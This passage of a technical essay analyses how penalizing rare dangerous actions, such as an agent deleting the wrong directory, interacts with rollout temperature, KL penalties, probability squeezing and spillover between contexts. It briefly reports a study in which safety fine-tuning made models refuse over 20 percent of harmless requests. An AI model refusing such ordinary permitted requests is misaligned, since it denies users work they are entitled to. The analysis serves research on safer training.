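To see how the second possibility works, consider a single decision with rewards $R(i)$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$. The trainer chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i \pi(i)R(i) - \beta\sum_i \pi(i)\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)}$$

Here β multiplies the KL penalty, so a larger β makes it stronger, the reverse of the convention in the first section. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the derivative with respect to each of them must equal the same constant $\lambda$ at the optimum:

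$$R(i) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)} - \beta = \lambda$$

Solving for $\pi(i)$ gives

$$\pi^*(i) = \frac{\pi_0(i)\,e^{R(i)/\beta}}{\sum_j \pi_0(j)\,e^{R(j)/\beta}}$$

The optimum multiplies each action's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to one. The distribution that supplied the samples doesn't appear in the formula. If β is 0.5 and C's reward is −1, C's factor is $e^{-2}$, so its probability falls from one in 1.3 million to about one in 9.3 million, whether the trainer found C at temperature 1, 2 or 3.

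Measuring the KL penalty at a different temperature can change the target. Suppose the trainer uses the matched rule and compares the policy with the reference model at the same raised temperature $T$. The reward then multiplies C's probability at temperature $T$ by $e^{R/\beta}$, before rescaling. This requires a logit change of $TR/\beta$, so the factor at temperature 1 is $e^{TR/\beta}$. At $T = 2$, with the same reward and β, C's probability falls by a factor of 55, to about one in 69 million.

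A trainer could get the same result at temperature 1 by halving β, but this would also double the effect of every other reward. For example, a penalty of 0.1 for asking the user a question would cut the odds of B against A by 33 percent instead of 18 percent.

The KL penalty allows unweighted samples because it removes the incentive to keep pushing. At the optimum, $R(i) - \beta\log(\pi^*(i)/\pi_0(i))$ has the same value for every action. The trainer can use this quantity as the reward and subtract its average over the samples:

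$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\left(R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - b\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

Here $b$ is that average. At the optimum, the inner bracket is zero for every sample, so the update is zero whatever $\mu$ is. In the example, C's adjusted reward starts at −1, while those of A and B are 0. As C becomes less likely, the KL term raises its adjusted reward, which reaches 0 once C's probability has fallen by a factor of $e^2$. Until then, training on hot samples reduces C's probability far more strongly than ordinary training would, but toward the same target.

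This appears to be the most favourable case for penalizing failures found at a raised temperature. It requires the KL term to be part of the reward for each sampled output, with both of its probabilities computed at temperature 1. A separate KL penalty averaged over the deployed policy's outputs would barely respond to C, as the first section explained, so it would do little to limit uncorrected updates from samples drawn at the raised temperature.

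The guarantee also has conditions that matter for agents. Cao and colleagues assume that each action leads to a fixed next state. When the environment responds unpredictably, the adjusted reward is no longer the same for every rollout at the optimum, so the update generally keeps changing the policy even there. With finite data, their bound on the loss of reward requires the samples to cover the situations that every candidate policy would visit. Hot sampling produces more rare actions, but it may produce fewer of the ordinary situations in which the deployed agent takes them.

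Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline relaxes this last requirement. Their method, asymmetric REINFORCE, subtracts a constant δ from the baseline, which strengthens the response to successes and weakens it to failures. They prove that training then needs to cover only the situations visited by one good policy, because the lower baseline discourages outputs missing from the data. Yao and colleagues offer a compatible interpretation, in which the lower baseline adds a term that trains the policy to imitate the sampled outputs.

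Imitating the samples is a reasonable way to be cautious when they come from an earlier version of a competent agent, but less suitable when they are drawn at raised temperature. With δ at 0.1, the imitation term initially pushes B up by about 13,500 per million samples, about 18 times as strong as the penalty on C. In the guarantee from Cao and colleagues, δ shrinks as the number of prompts grows. At 0.005, roughly its value for 10,000 prompts, the push on B would be about 670, still close to the penalty of 745 on C.

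### Rollout temperature in reasoning studies

At temperature 1, the matched, uncorrected and weighted rules are identical for fresh samples, so the choice between them makes no difference in many published experiments. At other temperatures, practice is mixed. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective for the temperature-$T$ policy itself, which corresponds to the matched rule. It likewise describes GRPO as sampling a group of rollouts at a chosen temperature and then updating the policy at that temperature. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao and colleagues) uses the uncorrected rule, sampling at several temperatures but training on log-probabilities at temperature 1. Identifying the rule therefore requires knowing both the rollout temperature and whether the training code divides the logits by that temperature before computing log-probabilities.

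Reported effects of temperature also conflict. In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics at four temperatures. Accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 19.1 percent after training at 0.9 to 29.0 percent at 1.1 and 29.3 percent at 1.2, then fell to 24.3 percent at 1.3. Training at 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. They suggest this happens because a model that begins to repeat itself at a low temperature rarely samples a coherent answer that would let it recover.

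Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was stable only at temperature 1.0. It was unstable at 1.2 and 1.5, and at 0.3 and 0.6 its answers became too short and its accuracy fell or collapsed. They attribute this to the samples being off-policy at any temperature other than 1.

The difference in baselines may explain part of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues imitate successful answers and subtract no baseline, so their updates pull the policy toward the distribution that produced the samples. Above temperature 1, that distribution is always flatter than the current policy. At temperature 2, if training fully matched it in each round, the logit gap between A and B would shrink from 3 to 1.5, then to 0.75, and keep halving. Below temperature 1, the gap would keep growing. Hou and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other answers to the same problem,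 which removes most of this pull. The two studies differ in many other ways, though, and neither tested this explanation.

Hou and colleagues also gave a reward of −1 to some of the bad outputs that high temperatures produce, namely repetitive, overlong or garbled answers, and they credit this penalty with preventing collapse. This shows that training can combine raised temperature with penalties and still improve a model's reasoning, but these faults were common enough to threaten training, unlike a one-in-a-million deletion. Their best temperature was also a mild 1.2, at which the probability of C is about one in 126,000, so a million samples would contain about eight wrong deletions instead of 745.

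Methods that choose the temperature automatically may work against a search for failures. Dang and colleagues train a controller to choose temperatures at which high-reward rollouts are likely and avoid those at which low-reward rollouts are likely. They report better results on five mathematics benchmarks than with fixed or hand-designed temperature schedules. In the A/B/C example, however, wrong deletions become more likely as temperature rises, so each penalized deletion would steer the controller away from the highest available temperature, where such deletions are easiest to find.

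## Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all the options must add up to one, so a penalty that makes a wrong deletion less likely makes at least one other option more likely. In the A/B/C example, A, the correct deletion, becomes more likely. Nearly all of its gain comes from B, the harmless confirmation request, because C, the wrong deletion, has almost no probability to begin with.

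### The gradient of one penalty

The log-probability of C is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$\ln p(C) = z_C - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of this with respect to C's own logit is $1 - p(C)$. With respect to any other logit $z_i$ it is $-p(i)$, because raising $z_i$ enlarges the denominator. A penalty moves every logit in the direction that lowers $\ln p(C)$, so a step of size $s$ changes them by

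$$\Delta z_C = -s\,(1-p(C)), \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p(i) \ \text{ for } i \neq C$$

The penalty lowers C's logit and raises every other option's logit in proportion to that option's current probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) points out that raising the most likely option's logit is an efficient way to make a rare output rarer, because that option dominates the softmax denominator. In the example, a small increase in A's logit lowers C's log-probability 95 percent as much as an equal decrease in C's own logit.

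Suppose the trainer uses the uncorrected rule, which computes log-probabilities at temperature 1, and the penalty times the learning rate is 1. One step lowers C's logit from −14 to −15, raises A's from 0 to 0.95, and raises B's from −3 to −2.95. The table shows the probabilities at temperature 1 after this step and after two more like it.

| Steps of size 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
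| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 99.2% | 0.76% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.29% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

B's probability falls even though its logit rises, because A's logit rises 20 times as much. At 20 million decisions a day, the first step cuts wrong deletions from about 16 to about 2 a day and confirmation requests from about 950,000 to about 395,000. At deployment, users would mainly notice the agent asking for confirmation less than half as often. If they relied on those requests to catch other mistakes, the agent could become more dangerous overall.

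Real training takes much smaller steps, but this makes little difference. Spreading the same total step over many tiny ones would leave B at 1.9 percent instead of 2.0.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao et al.) derives the same update and describes it as raising the probabilities of the other actions in proportion to their current values. Strictly, only the logits rise in proportion to the current probabilities. If the probabilities themselves rose in that proportion, A and B would keep their ratio of 20 to 1, and B would gain very slightly instead of losing more than half its share.

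In ordinary training at temperature 1, C's rarity weakens the changes to A and B as much as the change to C, so each unit of progress on C has the same side effect on B as it does under the uncorrected rule. The uncorrected rule's updates are 940 times as strong, which speeds up both the progress on C and the side effect on B.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. They prove that penalizing one output of a single softmax decision makes that output less likely and the likeliest of the other outputs more likely. The effect on the remaining outputs depends on the starting distribution. These outputs tend to lose probability when one option already dominates, and they lose more when the penalized output is rarer.

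The gradient above explains both tendencies. For a small step on a penalized output $y$, the log-probability of any other option $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ln p(i)}{ds} = p(i) + p(y) - \sum_j p(j)^2$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is, from near 0 when many options share the probability evenly to near 1 when one option dominates. An option gains probability only if its probability and the penalized output's add up to more than this sum. In the example the sum is 0.91, so a penalty on C raises the probability of A, which starts at 0.95, and lowers that of B, which starts at 0.05.

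B could gain probability more easily if the failure were more likely. Suppose the agent chose the wrong directory 50 percent of the time, chose the right one 45 percent of the time and asked for confirmation 5 percent of the time. B's total would be 0.55, which is greater than the sum of squares, 0.455, so penalizing the wrong deletion would make confirmation requests more common as well.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a simple 50-class classifier. When they penalized its most likely class, the probability moved to three other likely classes and the rest hardly changed. When they penalized a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the top class gained sharply and all the others fell, including the three that gained in the first case. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes.

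Ren and Sutherland's evidence from language models comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The pairs came from existing datasets, so the model might never have produced the rejected responses. They trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response. These generally fell, eventually including those of the preferred responses, while the total log-probability of the model's top choice at each token rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). The log-probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster when the models had first trained longer on the preferred responses, which makes their distributions more peaked.

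This is good evidence that penalizing unlikely text can concentrate a real model's output. But DPO rewards one whole response and penalizes another in each pair, and most of the rejected responses were ordinary English. A trainer who penalizes a few hundred wrong deletions among a million samples applies far fewer penalties, each to a much rarer action.

Squeezing moves probability to the most likely option, whether or not it is safe. If the agent's top choice in some context were to overwrite a backup, penalizing a rare wrong deletion in that context would make overwriting more common.

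### Negative training that keeps variety

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers per problem at temperature 1. They trained one version on only the incorrect answers, each with a reward of −1, and another on only the correct ones.

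The metric was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also depends on how varied the answers are, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 256 times gains nothing from the extra attempts.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
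|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Training on incorrect answers alone raised pass@1 almost as much as the standard algorithms did on MATH and AMC23, and it didn't reduce pass@256 on any of the three benchmarks. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its gain at pass@256 is two problems.) The model's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, stayed close to that of the untrained model, whereas training on correct answers alone reduced it quickly. A penalty raises the other options' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Zhu and colleagues attribute these results to this property of the gradient,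 which also causes squeezing. They regard it as useful because it moves the model toward alternatives that already have relatively high probability.

The two findings are compatible because the outcome depends on which output the trainer penalizes. On-policy sampling at temperature 1 mostly draws likely tokens, so most penalties fall on those. If A were the mistake in the example, a step of size 1 against it would raise B from 4.7 to 5.2 percent, because the probabilities of A and B add up to more than the sum of all the squared probabilities. It would also make C about 4 percent more likely, so the variety that this kind of penalty preserves includes dangerous, unlikely outputs.

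The source of the samples matters in another way when the trainer penalizes a whole rollout. Zhu and colleagues give every token in an answer the same reward, including tokens that had nothing to do with the mistake. If a choice has no effect on the outcome, on-policy penalties on it cancel out on average, because the policy samples and penalizes each option in proportion to its probability. With samples drawn at temperature 2 and log-probabilities computed at temperature 1, they don't cancel. The average change in the logits is then the difference between the two distributions:

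$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_i] = s\,\big(p_1(i) - p_2(i)\big)$$

For a step of size 1, this raises A's logit by 0.136 and lowers B's by 0.135. As a result, confirmation requests fall from 4.7 to 3.7 percent, although they were not involved in the failure. Both the matched rule and subtracting the average reward avoid this drift.

Zhu and colleagues' formula needs one correction before use on rare failures. They differentiate the sampled token's probability instead of its log-probability, so their update has an extra factor equal to that probability. As written, the formula would make a penalty on C about a million times weaker and produce almost no squeezing. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the update without this factor for a simplified form of GRPO, and its result matches the one used here.

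### Which candidates lose probability during reinforcement learning

Later studies of reinforcement learning suggest that negative training slows the concentration of probability on the top candidate without stopping it. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) ranked the candidates for each next token by probability and tracked the average log-probability at each rank while training Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Under GRPO, the top candidate gained probability relative to the lower-ranked ones and was more and more often the token sampled. Training on correct answers alone strengthened this trend, while training on incorrect answers alone weakened it, though the top candidate still gained.

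Peng and colleagues attribute the remaining concentration to the rank of the penalized token. Penalizing the top candidate flattens the distribution, while penalizing a lower-ranked one moves probability toward the top. Incorrect answers sampled at temperature 1 contain both kinds of token. A search for rare failures at a raised temperature produces far more lower-ranked tokens, and the failure itself is almost always one of them.

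He and colleagues instead divided the tokens by how uncertain the model was when it chose them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only one group of tokens at a time and tested it on AIME 2024. Penalizing the high-entropy tokens in failed answers improved the model about 1.5 times faster than penalizing the low-entropy ones and led to higher average accuracy. So the benefit of negative training came mainly from places where the model had several plausible ways to continue. A one-in-a-million deletion may occur where the model is nearly certain of something else, and there is less reason to expect a beneficial redistribution in that case.

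Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing also limits what GRPO can achieve. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems, its pass@128 on AIME 2025 did not rise steadily with further training. Squeezing could explain this, but concentration from rewarding correct answers would produce the same result. The rank measurements by Peng and colleagues are more direct evidence of squeezing.

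### From reasoning results to dangerous actions

These experiments measure log-probabilities, judged preferences and answers to mathematics problems. They show how probability can move during training, but not whether an agent deletes the wrong directory less often. Pass@k is especially easy to misapply. It counts a mathematics problem as solved if one of 256 attempts is correct, so a low-probability alternative can be valuable. For an agent, the preserved alternatives may include a dangerous action, which could do harm even if it occurred only once in many attempts.

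Pass@256 also covers a different range of probabilities, since 256 samples have only about a 0.03 percent chance of including a one-in-a-million output. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B at temperature 0.6 with a top-p cutoff of 0.95, which would exclude even B in the example because A's probability alone exceeds the cutoff. Their pass@k scores therefore could not show a loss of such alternatives, although their entropy measurements might. In the example, one step against C halves the entropy of the decision.

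The mathematical results support the narrower claim that penalizing a model's common mistakes need not make it less capable or less varied. The derivation gives reason to doubt that this also holds for penalties on very rare actions.

### Protecting the other actions

A trainer can control where the probability goes by pairing each penalty with rewards in the same context. Suppose C gets a penalty of 1 and A and B each get a reward of 0.5. The proportional terms cancel, so the logits of A and B both rise by 0.5. Their odds against each other stay the same, and C becomes about 4.5 times less likely relative to either.

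The cancellation requires the paired outputs to share a context. Ren notes that two responses to one prompt share a context only until their first different token. He tested the effect of this in a small model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, trained on random sequences. The model's predictions became flatter when he only rewarded sequences, and more peaked when he rewarded and penalized equal numbers of them. At temperature 2, two rollouts of an agent task would probably diverge long before the deletion, so rewarding one good rollout for every bad one would not produce the cancellation. The trainer would have to return to the moment before the deletion and reward safe alternatives there.

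Ren and Sutherland propose making the rejected responses more likely before penalizing them. They first trained a model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. The other responses lost probability more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the baseline's in 69 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 percent of those judged by Claude. For a dangerous action, this method would mean first teaching the agent to perform it. A trainer would have to be confident that the later penalties would undo that training in every context it had affected.

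Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, instead fade the penalty when a rejected response is already unlikely. They multiply the rejected response's term in the loss by a gate:

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(s-\tau)}}$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the gate closes. With their values of $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$, the gate is nearly 1 when $s$ is well above 0.10 and never falls below about 0.007.

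On Pythia-410M, a small open model, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 and that of unrelated responses by 27.6. With the gate, the log-probability of preferred responses rose by 1.2 and that of unrelated responses fell by only 1.4. In the same comparison, Ren and Sutherland's remedy lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 12.2. But the gate also weakened the intended effect, lowering the log-probability of rejected responses by about 7 instead of 26. The smaller reduction may be enough for a response that is merely worse than another, but a developer trying to eliminate a rare failure might want the larger one.

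When the wrong deletion is a single token, this gate would shrink the 745 pushes from a million samples at temperature 2 to the equivalent of 5. The 10 percent threshold is far too high for this purpose, because a one-in-a-million failure counts as already solved. A developer could set the threshold near an acceptable failure rate, such as one in a billion.

The gate also has the opposite weakness when the failure is one rare token in a long response. If a 100-token response contains one token as unlikely as C and 99 nearly certain ones, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 87 percent. The gate stays fully open, and squeezing occurs at the rare token as before. Mouiche and Bahi's alternative gate uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, so it would miss the rare token too. Preventing the squeezing would require a separate gate for each token.

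The KL-adjusted reward from the previous section can protect B as well as limit the penalty on C. With β at 0.5, one step of size 1 raises C's adjusted reward from −1 to about −0.04, so almost no penalty on C remains. The same step raises B's adjusted reward from 0 to 0.44, because B has become less likely than in the reference model. Since B makes up 18 percent of the samples at temperature 2, later updates would quickly restore its probability.

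Some remedies designed for reasoning would be risky here. Peng and colleagues spread the reward for a correct token over several top candidates and strengthen penalties only on the top one. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 on mathematics, but it would not strengthen the penalty on a rare deletion, which is never the top candidate. They also tested an entropy bonus in a toy problem with six correct sequences of actions. Plain GRPO settled on one sequence. The bonus recovered all six but also spread probability to wrong actions, and accuracy fell to 48 percent. In an agent, such a bonus could bring back both confirmation requests and wrong deletions.

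Huo and colleagues alternate ordinary reinforcement learning with phases in which the model imitates its own rollouts, favouring those it gives low probability. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a pass@128 of 63.3 on the BRUMO benchmark, 10 points higher than with GRPO. The imitated rollouts can include incorrect answers, so a developer using the method on an agent would first have to remove every dangerous rollout.

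### Making all the logits larger

As the previous section explained, training under the matched rule can also avoid the penalties by doubling every logit. This makes wrong deletions rarer, but it also reduces all the other variety in the agent's behaviour, so confirmation requests become rarer too.

How strongly the matched rule favours this depends on how closely reward follows the logits. If $J$ is the average reward at temperature $T$ and training multiplies every logit by $m$, then at the start of training, where $m = 1$,

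$$\frac{dJ}{dm} = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p_T}(r, z)$$

where Cov is the covariance between an option's reward and its logit. With a penalty of −1 on C alone, the derivative at temperature 2 is only 0.005. Suppose instead that 10 percent of the samples at temperature 2 were stray tokens with logits of about −14, and each one earned −1 by ruining the task. The derivative would then be about 0.6, or 120 times as large. The incentive to enlarge the logits would come almost entirely from garbled text, with the dangerous action contributing very little.

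A real network might respond differently from this derivation. For example, it could learn to recover from stray tokens or lower the logits of particular kinds of nonsense.

For a modest reduction in C's probability, enlarging all the logits preserves more variety than squeezing does. The table compares four ways to cut C's odds against A about sevenfold at temperature 1.

| Change to the logits | Confirmation requests (B) afterwards |
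|---|---|
| Lower C's logit alone | 4.7% |
| Multiply all logits by 1.14 | 3.2% |
| One penalty step on C under the matched rule | 2.5% |
| One penalty step on C under the uncorrected rule | 2.0% |

The matched rule squeezes less than the uncorrected rule because it distributes the logit increase according to the probabilities at temperature 2, where B's probability is 18 percent instead of 5. Subtracting the average reward from the uncorrected rule gives the same 2.5 percent.

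A developer can check for overall sharpening by running the original agent at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 gives the same probabilities as doubling the logits. If the trained agent makes as few confirmation requests as the original does at the lower temperature, and is no less likely to delete the wrong directory, the training has achieved nothing that lowering the temperature would not. The sharpening could still be useful for a model whose users cannot change the temperature, but the developer could produce it without searching for failures.

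Sharpening also makes failures more common in any context where the dangerous action is already the most likely one. In the earlier example with logits of 0 for C, −1 for A and −3 for B, the agent deletes the wrong directory 71 percent of the time at temperature 1. Doubling the logits raises this to 88 percent.

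## What changes when the task has many steps

The calculations so far held the context fixed. Over a task of hundreds of actions, raising the temperature changes where failures occur as well as how often, so many of the penalties may be for failures in situations the agent would never reach at its deployment temperature. But the agent may also learn to avoid situations in which one bad command does serious harm, and it could keep that habit at the deployment temperature.

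### Stray tokens fill the context

Contexts at different temperatures can come to differ even when every action is sensible. Over 20 decisions in the A/B/C example, 38 percent of runs at temperature 1 contain no confirmation request, compared with 2 percent at temperature 2. The network may compute different logits after asking its user several questions than after asking none.

The rest of the vocabulary causes a much larger drift because it contains so many tokens. Suppose each step also has 100,000 junk tokens, each with a logit of −20, which is 20 below A. At temperature 1, each junk token is about 400 times less likely than C. The table applies this distribution to every token of a 50-token tool call.

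| Temperature | Share of probability on junk | Chance that a 50-token call contains no junk | Junk tokens sampled for each wrong deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 99% | 250 |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 0.13% | 1,800 |
| 2 | 79% | practically zero | 5,000 |

If the trainer penalizes every failed command, nearly all the penalties at temperature 1.5 or 2 fall on garbled text. Penalizing only wrong deletions doesn't solve this, because most wrong deletions at these temperatures also follow garbled text. At temperature 1.5, about one in 800 wrong deletions comes after 50 clean tokens.

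Raising the temperature for the whole run can make the relevant failure harder to find. At temperature 1, the agent writes 50 clean tokens and then deletes the wrong directory about once in 1.3 million attempts. At 1.5, the deletion (C) is 86 times as likely once the agent reaches the decision, but the agent so rarely writes 50 clean tokens first that the full sequence occurs only about once in 11.5 million attempts. With these numbers, raising the temperature for the whole run helps only if the decision comes within about 33 tokens at temperature 1.5, or about three at temperature 2.

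Real logits are less uniform than this, but coding agents fail in much the same way. Without truncation, Roush and colleagues' Qwen3.5-9B agent resolved 34 of the 100 software issues at temperature 1 and none at 1.5. Across three Qwen3.5 models at 1.5, agents using top-p averaged 6.6 malformed actions per episode and those using top-k averaged 15. At temperature 2, the test software ended such episodes after three to nine steps. Runs that short would end before the agent reached a dangerous decision that normally comes late in a task.

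Gemma-4-31B tolerated higher temperatures, resolving about half of its issues at 1.5 under every sampling rule that Roush and colleagues compared. They suspect that a cap on Gemma's logits keeps its distribution peaked, although they didn't test this separately. Because models differ, a developer would have to find the usable range of temperatures for each one. These experiments changed only how the agents sampled, without training them, so they don't show what an agent would learn from being penalized for failures in such runs.

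### When a lesson carries over to another context

A penalty given after garbled text can still affect the deployed agent, because the network uses the same parameters in every context. Ren and Sutherland break the effect of one small training step into three factors. If the network trains on output $y_u$ in context $x_u$, its log-probabilities in another context $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

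Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context, and it contains the reward or penalty. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in the logits of the other context into changes in log-probability. The factor that links the two contexts is the kernel,

$$\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)^{\top}$$

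where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $z$ for its logits. The kernel is large when the same parameters influence the logits of both contexts in similar ways, and near zero when the two contexts depend on unrelated parameters. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Ren and Sutherland found that training on images of a 4 also raised the probability of the answer "4" for images of a 9, which look similar.

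If we treat the kernel as a single number, we can define κ as its value between the hot and clean contexts divided by its value within the hot context. If penalties in a garbled context lower C's logit by 4.6, as in the earlier example, C's logit in the clean context falls by 4.6κ. The deployed agent's wrong deletions then fall by 90 percent if κ is 0.5, by 37 percent if it is 0.1, and by less than 5 percent if it is 0.01. The side effects on other actions carry over in the same proportion.

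No published work appears to measure κ between a garbled agent context and its clean counterpart, but related measurements suggest that it might not be small. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the same decomposition for reinforcement learning and splits the kernel into two parts, one of which depends only on how well the network's feature vectors align. A feature vector is the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. Between unrelated samples, the average cosine similarity of these vectors was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. The similarities varied widely for Qwen, with a minimum of 0.04.

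Transfer through this part of the kernel is crude. Tomihari proves that when the feature vectors have a positive inner product, rewarding a token raises that token more than any other in every context. With the sign reversed, penalizing a token lowers it the most. If C's distinguishing token is the directory name "archive", a penalty would make "archive" less likely even where it is the right directory to delete. Distinguishing the contexts where it is right from those where it is wrong depends on the other part of the kernel, which reflects how the feature vectors respond to training.

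Safety training can cause this kind of overreach. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B learned to refuse more than 90 percent of harmful requests, and Qwen2.5-1.5B more than 75 percent. But all three also refused over 20 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Partway through training, the smallest model assigned about a 10 percent probability to refusals even when asked to describe how a hurricane forms.

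Lu and colleagues found that the kernel between harmful and harmless requests was high and stayed roughly constant throughout training. Adding an earlier training stage that separated the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request reduced the unwanted refusals. Their models learned by imitating written refusals and received no penalties, but the kernel applies to both kinds of training. For the file-deleting agent, the equivalent side effect would be a reluctance to delete anything.

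Spillover can also strengthen a bad action. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They updated a model on one prompt-action pair and measured how the probabilities for other pairs changed. These shifted noticeably, most when the same action appeared under a different prompt. Successive prompts in an agent task are nearly identical because each adds only one new observation, so the samples were much more alike than those in the mathematics dataset GSM8K.

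During training with GRPO, the agent came to take some flawed actions more consistently, even though they appeared more often in failed runs than in successful ones. Liu and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If the agent takes a flawed action with probability $q$ and the action adds a risk $r$ of failure, the action's expected training signal is $-qr(1-q)$. Rewards for similar good actions push the other way with strength $c$. The flawed action becomes more likely whenever $c$ exceeds $qr(1-q)$.

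This model supports raising the temperature if it also holds for very rare actions, which Liu and colleagues did not study. Suppose $r$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.0001. In ordinary training, C starts at less than one in a million, so the corrective signal is much weaker than the push and C's probability climbs to about one in 10,000. At temperature 2, C starts at about one in 1,300 in the original three-action example, so the corrective signal is stronger than the push and C becomes rarer until it settles at one in 10,000. That corresponds to about one in 70 million at temperature 1. The comparison assumes that the push is equally strong at both temperatures and that training happens in clean contexts.

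Liu and colleagues trained the agent to classify actions as good or bad alongside its main task, to make its representations of similar-looking actions more distinct. They report better task performance, but the actions they tried to suppress were common mistakes such as pointless repetition, not rare and dangerous ones.

For the deletion agent, a developer could adapt their one-step test by applying a single penalty in a hot context, then measuring the change in C's probability in a clean version of the same context. That change would directly estimate how much of the penalty's effect transfers.

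### Caution learned under noise

Besides learning from failures in strange contexts, an agent in a hot rollout learns which ordinary situations are risky for an agent that sometimes acts at random. Reinforcement learning researchers have long illustrated this with cliff walking, in which an agent must cross a grid from one side to the other with a cliff along the bottom edge. Every step carries a small penalty, and stepping off the cliff carries a large one. The shortest route runs right beside the cliff.

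SARSA and Q-learning are two algorithms that learn different routes here. Both estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and both explore by occasionally moving in a random direction. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, SARSA updates its estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Q-learning replaces $Q(s',a')$ with $\max_b Q(s',b)$, the value of the best next action. SARSA's estimates therefore include the cost of future random moves, while Q-learning's assume that the agent will act perfectly from then on.

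Suppose a tenth of the moves are random in one of four directions, the cliff is ten squares long, and the penalty is 1 for each step and 100 for a fall. Walking along the edge gives a 22 percent chance of falling, which adds an average penalty of about 22. Walking one row higher adds two steps but makes a fall very unlikely, since it would take two bad moves in quick succession. SARSA learns the higher route, while Q-learning learns the route along the edge. If the developer then removes the random moves, neither agent falls, but the SARSA agent still takes the higher route, so any noise that remains or returns is much less likely to make it fall.

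An agent that works on files could learn a similar habit. Suppose it must make 50 decisions, each of which could delete an irreplaceable file. It loses 100 points for a wrong deletion unless it first makes a copy, which uses up 1 point. In the original three-action example at temperature 2, the chance of at least one wrong deletion is 3.7 percent, so an agent without a copy loses 3.7 points on average, and copying is worthwhile. At temperature 1 it loses 0.004 points on average, so copying wouldn't be worthwhile unless the penalty exceeded about 25,000 points. An agent trained at temperature 2 would therefore have a reason to copy first, and it might continue to do so at temperature 1.

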